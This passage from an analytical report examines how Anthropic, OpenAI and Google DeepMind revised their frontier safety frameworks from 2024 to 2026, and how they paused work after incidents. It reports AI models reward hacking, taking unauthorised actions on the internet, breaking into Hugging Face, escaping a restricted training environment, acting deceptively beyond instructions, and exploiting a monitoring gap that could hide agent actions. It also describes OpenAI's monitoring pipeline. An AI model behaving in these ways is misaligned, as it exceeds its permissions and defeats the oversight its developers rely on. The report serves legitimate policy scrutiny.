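| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | An automatic trigger becomes a checkpoint, and full assessments can be six months apart | Trigger, consequence | Looser |
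| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of a threshold | Default | Stricter |
| 4 February 2025 | FSF 2.0 | Release at a Critical level needs an approved safety case | Evidence | Stricter |
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Adds thresholds, but drops a promise to define tests in advance | Trigger | Mixed |
| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Adds reports on safeguards, removes persuasion and allows for weaker safeguards if a rival has none | Evidence, trigger, consequence | Mixed |
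| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | The security standard covers fewer insiders | Consequence | Looser |
| 22 September 2025 | FSF 3.0 | Some internal uses need a safety case | Consequence | Stricter |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Ends the promise to pause and adds public Risk Reports | Consequence, evidence | Looser on stopping, stricter on publishing |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Notes that Anthropic may pause anyway | Consequence | Little change |
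| 17 April 2026 | FSF 3.1 | Adds Tracked levels below the Critical ones | Trigger | Stricter |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | The Trust can request outside reviews | Evidence | Stricter |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | Rewords the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Trigger | Different |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Rewords the automated-research threshold and shows the full Risk Report to fewer staff | Trigger, evidence | Mostly looser |
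| 18 August 2026 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI announces a rewrite | Not specified | Not yet clear |

Over these three years, Anthropic took on more duties to publish and fewer duties to stop. None of the changes listed in its change log made the policy harder to amend. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

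### The RSP after its first year

Anthropic's first RSP required much stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (the third of its AI Safety Levels), for any model that could survive and spread on its own. Anthropic called this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. In October 2024, it replaced this automatic trigger with a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to put them in place.

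Anthropic explained that it had set the original trigger while it was still learning about the threat, and had since concluded that models at that level did not need ASL-3 protection. This is the right kind of reason for changing a rule because it concerns the danger rather than the burden of following the rule. But only Anthropic judged whether the original trigger had been too strict. The same revision also added a threshold for AI research.

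Anthropic lengthened the gap between full assessments after recently missing the three-month deadline by three days. It disclosed this along with three other lapses. It had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. It had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. And in one field it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. It judged that none of the lapses posed more than a minimal risk.

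A three-day delay is a poor reason to add three months between tests, so the case for the longer gap depends on Anthropic's claim that less frequent tests would be more thorough. The lapse over the safety margin is better evidence that the first RSP was badly written, because by its own account Anthropic had promised a margin that its methods could not measure with confidence.

Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week after the revision and kept the model at the lower ASL-2 level, so there is no sign that the company loosened the trigger to allow the launch.

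### A narrower security standard before Claude Opus 4

The timing is harder to dismiss in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to launch its first model under ASL-3. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 31 March, seven weeks before the launch, it dropped that promise, so it no longer had to have tests for ASL-4 ready. It argued that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

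The second change narrowed the range of people ASL-3 security was meant to stop from stealing a model's weights. It had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. In version 2.2, on 14 May, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May.

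Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the biological and chemical threats behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, is more likely than theft to give them that access. Few employees could steal the weights, and the threshold for AI research mostly concerned sabotage by the model, not theft.

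The argument depends on a judgement about likelihood. An insider who stole the weights could publish or sell them, and many people could then run the model without safeguards. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is the more likely route and that so few employees hardly change the risk, but it gives no figures in its explanation and cites no new evidence since October 2024, when the wider standard was already in force.

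The date may have an innocent explanation, which is that staff read the standard more closely when they were about to apply it than when they wrote it, and found that it required something pointless. The public record does not show whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard on 22 May. If it could, the change made little difference to the launch, but otherwise the old rule would have required Anthropic to wait.

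### OpenAI's second version

Under its 2023 draft framework, OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in four areas, after accounting for its safeguards, and could not release a model that scored above medium. In April 2025 it switched to two levels, High and Critical, based on a model's abilities, and judged separately whether the safeguards were adequate. It also promised Safeguards Reports describing each model's protections and the evidence that they work.

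OpenAI shortened the list of dangers that could trigger the rule. To qualify for full tracking, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the four original areas, from the framework and said it would deal with it through its guidelines for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It put long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological threats on a research list, where its main duty is to study them.

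It makes sense for a rule that depends on tests to require that a danger be measurable, but some dangers are hard to measure for the same reason they are dangerous. For example, OpenAI put sandbagging on the research list, although sandbagging can make tests for the other dangers unreliable.

OpenAI published this version a day before it released its o3 model. It wrote that its models had so far been safe to deploy because of their limitations, and that this was about to change. Three months later it treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology for the first time. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had revised its rule just before the demanding requirements began to apply.

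### Safety cases for internal use at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's main revisions made its framework stricter. In February 2025 it began to require an approved safety case before releasing a model at a Critical level. In September it extended the requirement to large-scale internal uses of models that could automate AI research, since a model can do damage inside the company that built it. It added the Tracked levels in April 2026.

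The September extension, made eight weeks before the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, is one of the few changes at the three companies that added a point where work must wait for approval. Most of the other changes that made the frameworks stricter added a report or a review.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic was still promising not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Under a footnote in the 2024 version of its framework, however, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge how much risk AI systems, including its own, posed and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

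On 24 February 2026, Anthropic revised its framework to separate what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put the demanding requirements in the second group. Anthropic previously had to stop if its safeguards fell short, and going ahead was the exception. Going ahead is now the normal case, and Anthropic has to explain why in a Risk Report.

Anthropic gave several reasons besides the argument from competition. It had written detailed safeguards only for the levels it expected to reach soon, hoping that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed the rest, but governments had moved slowly. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Evidence about danger also kept going out of date. Anthropic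 supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since a quiet redefinition would have attracted much less criticism than an open retreat.

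The date is awkward, though, because only two weeks earlier Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research, while warning that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to document a case that it had found and reduced the main risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway, so the rewrite didn't spare it that work. The rewrite did remove the duty to stop if such a case failed.

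On 2 April, in version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no commitment required it. Anthropic pointed out that it had always been free to do so. The sentence may help an employee argue for a pause by giving them something to cite, but nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic used this freedom on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary.

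### Commitments that depend on competitors

The RSP's remaining firm commitments are in an appendix on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
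| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Some competitor with such a model has weak safeguards | Nothing specific | No |

Delaying lets rivals catch up, so Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead can expire before its safeguards are ready. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals keep working, it will delay for about four months at most, even if the safeguards take a year.

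The promise to match careful competitors is weak in a different way, because a single careless competitor cancels it. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and companies keep much of that evidence secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

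The first real test came in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic determined in an amended prospectus filed on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

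The two findings are compatible, but they make it hard to say what Anthropic is now obliged to do. The definition of "highly capable" refers to a model and the determination to a trend. If Anthropic will soon have such a model and no competitor will, the promise to delay applies. Zinner reports that Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it meant or when it expected them. Investors learned of the determination from the prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement.

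OpenAI's clause on rivals works in the opposite direction. Its requirements stay in force unless another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, in which case OpenAI may adjust them. OpenAI sets four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
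- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This clause is better designed than Anthropic's appendix because the strict rule is the default and the trigger for loosening it, a rival's release, is visible to everyone. But if the rival's model has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective, so the real limit is the judgement about overall risk. A company can usually argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available. If every company had the same clause, all of them could end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company.

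Google DeepMind had reserved a similar freedom two months before OpenAI did, when it wrote in the second FSF that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. By February 2026, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

### New powers for the Trust

Two months after Anthropic removed the pause commitment, it strengthened outside scrutiny. Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and the chief executive cannot refuse. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings.

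Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used the power when Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August, and he thinks it should at least use it for the following report. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, under a separate arrangement for a broader assessment. A review can embarrass the company, but even a very critical one does not block a model.

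In July, version 3.4 moved partly the other way. Anthropic had shared complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely. In return, it has to show where it has cut material from the public version, as it had already done in its previous report.

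### Disputes over broken commitments

A company can avoid breaking its rule by revising it in time, so clear breaches are rare. Anthropic itself admitted its 2024 lapses. The main disputes since then are about how to interpret OpenAI's framework.

In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not implemented the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that these applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said the model had not shown this ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes the exchange.

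The critics have the better reading of the requirement. OpenAI lists protection against misalignment among the safeguards required at the High level before large-scale internal deployment, and the list doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" come from the neighbouring description of the risk. OpenAI can reasonably answer that the safeguards exist to deal with that risk. But if competent readers can interpret the rule in opposite ways, the company can choose when to obey it.

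The break-in at Hugging Face in July made OpenAI's reading harder to rely on. The models involved reportedly worked independently for days, and Fortune points out that this would seem to count as long-range autonomy. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored some of its research runs in which models used tools. Whether OpenAI broke the framework is still unsettled, because it could argue that an evaluation is not a large-scale internal deployment.

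The Astra case raises a question about the instruction to halt development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. By 18 August 2026, with only preliminary evidence that Astra was Critical, OpenAI had paused many Astra workloads and was continuing others under stricter security. It confirmed that Astra was Critical on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

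OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and the framework permits a release once safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may well have met its own standard, but the 2025 text did not contain that standard or require OpenAI to publish it before resuming work. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the company set the requirements before it judged the model against them.

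OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time because of the incident and Astra's abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described the change more mildly, promising to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. If OpenAI does this, the rule will apply earlier than it does now. OpenAI announced the change 16 days before Astra's release.

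### How often revisions come just before launches

Six revisions appeared between October 2024 and September 2025, and four of them came within eight days before a launch.

| Revision | Next launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 days |
| FSF 2.0 | Experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro | 1 day |
| RSP 2.1 | Claude Opus 4 | 52 days |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | o3 | 1 day |
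| RSP 2.2 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 days |
| FSF 3.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 57 days |

If a company launches an important model every 60 days, a randomly chosen date has about a 13% chance (8 in 60) of falling in the eight days before a launch. Fewer than one of the six revisions would be expected to fall in that window by chance. The count is rough because it depends on which launches count as important, but companies seem to revise their frameworks with an upcoming launch in mind.

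That may have an innocent explanation. A company may want to assess its new model under its new rules, and in Google DeepMind's case, many AI companies had also promised to publish frameworks by a summit in Paris six days later. The direction of the changes is more informative than their dates. If companies were only correcting mistakes, they should find about as many rules that were too weak as too strict. In the last two months before Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added some thresholds for later models, but every change to the requirements for that launch made them easier to meet.

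A notice period would remove most of the suspicion. If a looser rule took effect only 60 days after publication, Anthropic's narrower security standard could not have applied until 13 July 2025, and the company would have had to meet the earlier standard for its 22 May launch or postpone it. Urgent changes that made a rule stricter could still take effect at once.

### The case for honest goals and the case against

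The companies' best defence is that nobody knew how to write these rules in 2023. Anthropic promised a safety margin it could not measure and safeguards it had not defined. When it found that no company could meet the higher security requirements alone, it could weaken them, break them, stop for years or change the policy openly. On this view, changing the policy openly was the most honest choice, because a goal the company means to reach is worth more than a promise everyone expects it to break.

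There is some evidence that goals without penalties get results. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks of its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system's results with those of bounties that ran from April to September. It had also met two easier goals by April.

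Amodei adds that the broader strategy has worked, writing that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that rivals copy responsible practices when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of those practices.

The critics' best reply is that a promise to stop has value only when stopping would hurt the company. The promise barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from the higher thresholds, and it helped the company win trust. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, and it withdrew the promise. Rivals and slow governments were foreseeable from the start, so under the earlier test for judging an override, they count as problems that the people who wrote the rule already knew about.

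The success of the new goals doesn't answer this objection, because Anthropic could build a better system for finding jailbreaks without holding back a model. The goals show that it will spend money and effort on safety, but the old promise was about what it would give up. The changes also resemble NASA's waivers, in that each looked modest beside the version before it. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin, then the promise to define tests in advance, then part of the security standard, and finally the pause.

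Anthropic had good grounds for withdrawing requirements that might have stopped it for years, since it doubted that it would keep them. But those grounds do not explain why it gave up every unilateral promise to stop. For example, it could have promised to pause for up to three months, whatever its rivals did. It could have kept that promise, and the pause would have given it time to finish a late safeguard or persuade others to act.

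The revision histories cannot show whether the frameworks have made AI safer. Anthropic says that the RSP led it to build better classifiers for dangerous requests and that it was able to introduce ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. Some other companies built classifiers like these, but the leading ones also had frameworks, so there is no similar company without one to compare them with. The change logs also record only the amendments that leaders adopted, so they omit any looser rule that a board refused and any risky launch that staff dropped early because they knew the framework would forbid it.

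### The invented case

Suppose the invented lab's rule requires it to wait until 26 April for the safeguard. On 20 February, its managers propose an amendment modelled on one of the real revisions.

| Model for the amendment | What changes at the lab | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | An unclear result leads to more tests and faster work on the safeguard, but no stop | 1 March |
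| Anthropic, May 2025 | The safeguard no longer has to stop the hardest attackers, which saves three weeks | 5 April |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The safeguard becomes a recommendation for the industry | 1 March |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The lab may weaken the safeguard once a rival releases a high-risk model without one | 26 April, since the rival releases on 10 May |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | An independent trust can order an outside review of the lab's reports | 26 April |

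The amendment modelled on May 2025 would probably meet the least resistance, because it looks technical, affects only part of one safeguard and saves $150 million. The board would need to know how likely the excluded attackers are to attack, and whether anyone would have suggested leaving them out if the run were still a year away.

With a 60-day notice period, any amendment loosening the rule would take effect on 21 April, five days before the safeguard was ready. The managers could then save at most about $36 million by changing the rule, and they would have to defend the change in public for two months first.

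## When companies have paused or delayed, 2025 and 2026

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed some of their most advanced work at least eight times. A capability threshold clearly triggered only one of these stops or delays. Most of the others followed incidents or a judgement by leaders or researchers that something was wrong.

| When (2026) | What stopped | What set it off | Did a written rule require it? | How long | What ended it |
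|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | Staff found flawed tasks | None cited | About a month | Repairs and fresh checks |
| Summer | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in | None cited | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Summer | Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning, and cybersecurity tests | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | None cited | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | New monitoring |
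| Summer | OpenAI: its largest planned run | The break-in and the Astra finding | Partly | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| August | OpenAI: some internal work on Astra, and its release | Tests could not rule out the Critical level | Partly | 27 days until release | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model gained internet access | None cited | At most 11 days | Fixes and new tests |
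| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | None cited | Permanently | Nothing |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Leaders raised the standard | None cited | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

In their posts about the summer's pauses, both companies wrote "we" and did not name the person or committee that gave the order. McKee's test of control requires a named person, and the posts do not meet that requirement.

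The table leaves out stops that came from governments. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control directive led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after their launch. Quartz (2026) reported that government and other outside testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

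The best-known use of a threshold in 2025 did not stop a launch. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, and it had not established that Opus 4 could give such help.

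The RSP in force at the time required this. Anthropic had to show that a model was well short of the threshold or protect it as though it had crossed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the final decision. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic called the step precautionary and left itself free to withdraw the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

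Anthropic went ahead with the launch because it judged that the safeguards met its standard, part of which it had narrowed eight days earlier. If the safeguards had been late, the same rule would have required a delay. Counting pauses therefore misses cases where a threshold got a company to finish its safeguards on time.

### Anthropic's freeze in April 2026

Nearly a year later, Anthropic stopped part of its work because its training had become unreliable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two steps it took before the summer's incidents. In February, staff saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or finding ways to earn high scores without doing the task. They threw away three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

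By the spring, staff were producing new training tasks faster than they could check them. They also found that they had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, in some runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that managed them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and restored them only after repairing them.

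An outside critic thought the freeze came late. A technical error had exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the part of training that assigns rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a smaller error of the same kind had already affected Claude Opus 4.6, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then.

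At about the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer. Few of the other pauses had end conditions written down beforehand. Anthropic has not published its criteria, however, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

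### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's first pause of the summer was a response to its agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Other research and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) reported.

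Sam Altman explained OpenAI's two-week halt as a judgement. In a post quoted by SmarterX, he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outpacing safety, and that he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress". OpenAI did not cite a rule that required the halt, and its Preparedness Framework contains no instruction to stop training after an accident.

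OpenAI was also under outside pressure. It announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down, TechSpot noted. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of that letter, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The break-in is still the most likely cause, since the repairs dealt with the weaknesses it had exposed. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the pause would have lasted without the pressure.

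The most lasting result was a new monitoring system. Detectors check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to delay.

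OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, although the figure varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model rather than updating its weights, so the monitoring uses much less than 20% of OpenAI's total compute. A company that used 30% of its compute for monitored inference would need about 6% more compute.

OpenAI has not published the full cost of stopping. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes engineers' time and the value of the delayed research, which are probably the larger costs.

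### Anthropic's pauses in the same summer

Anthropic found similar problems when it checked its records. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

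In response, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests and, briefly, internal ones on unreleased models. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks while it built a new monitor. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Restarting task by task took longer than restarting everything at once would have, but it let Anthropic hold back work that had not yet passed a check.

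Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were "a good first step". He wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and it seemed to him that serious preventive controls were still missing.

### Astra, from August to September

The Astra case comes closest to a threshold working as intended. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the Astra model. The next day it announced a pause on internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved paused work into more secure systems.

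OpenAI's written rule required only part of its slowdown of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. But in early August OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, so it acted earlier than the framework required. The halt was also only partial, because work that met the new security requirements could continue.

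The evidence became stronger over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

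OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. Four days later, on 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical, the level that calls for a halt, and said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had set new security requirements by then, but the threshold had little separate effect on the restart, because OpenAI announced the Critical finding and the decision that the safeguards were adequate together.

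OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and initially limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It offered two main results in support:

- **Misuse:** in tests that tried to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse.
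- **Unauthorised actions:** OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks along with a tempting chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

The second result is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if Astra had recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

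### A second pause and a shelved model

Less than a month later, OpenAI paused again. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that within hours the company said it had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

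TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. The incidents on government websites had become public earlier, but they did not prompt the pause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a configuration error had given the model limited internet access. OpenAI barred internet access, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement.

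"Confident" is a weak condition for restarting, because only OpenAI can say when it has been met. Testing the repaired systems with simulated break-outs gave the decision a firmer basis, but outsiders had no role in the testing that they could report on. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that they had not verified this.

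On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases. It also confirmed, after a Wall Street Journal report earlier that day, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to do more than people had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

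OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model on 1 September, and four weeks later it rejected Astra's successor for poor alignment. This is the strongest example of a company giving something up, since OpenAI had already paid to train the successor. It also shows how quickly evidence about one model stops applying to the next.

OpenAI has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. The Preparedness Framework does not include deception among its tracked capabilities, so none of its thresholds covers it directly. Outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard if a rival were about to launch. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

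### Anthropic's delay to its next model

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic, and news outlets disagreed about what it covered. Fortune ran the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and Eadicicco also reported a pause in release. ABC News reported a delay in training.

Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic was not holding back a finished model. The later start will probably mean a later release, but customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

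Amodei says no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and weight security than it had at the time. It therefore raised its standard shortly before a run and waited to meet it, whereas most of the revisions before earlier launches had made a requirement easier to meet.

A published threshold might have played some part in the delay. Anthropic determined in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, and under the RSP it would have to delay if it also had clear evidence of a significant lead. But Amodei presents the delay as voluntary, and says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also still considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", so the delay is better understood as an attempt to slow down than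 as a first step towards stopping.

Amodei argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland modeled the effect on dangerous capabilities as a delay of only two or three days. Both could be right, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while the next one is delayed.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to spend its compute on later training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. Anthropic could answer the question by letting an auditor compare the delay with its earlier training schedule.

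The end of the delay also depends on judgement. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). The company's shares rose on the news, though one day's trading is only weak evidence that a pause need not frighten shareholders.

### Models that staff would not release

A company can also hold a model back for months without announcing a pause. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated whether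 to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Keeping a model internal would satisfy a rule about release but leave much of the danger in place. Anthropic told Axios that doing so does not make a model safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The report relies on what employees told journalists, so it can't show how common these doubts are or whether senior leaders share them. But it suggests the announced pauses had not settled the question at either company. Anthropic announced its delay six days later, but Amodei did not link the two.

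### Going ahead against a rule

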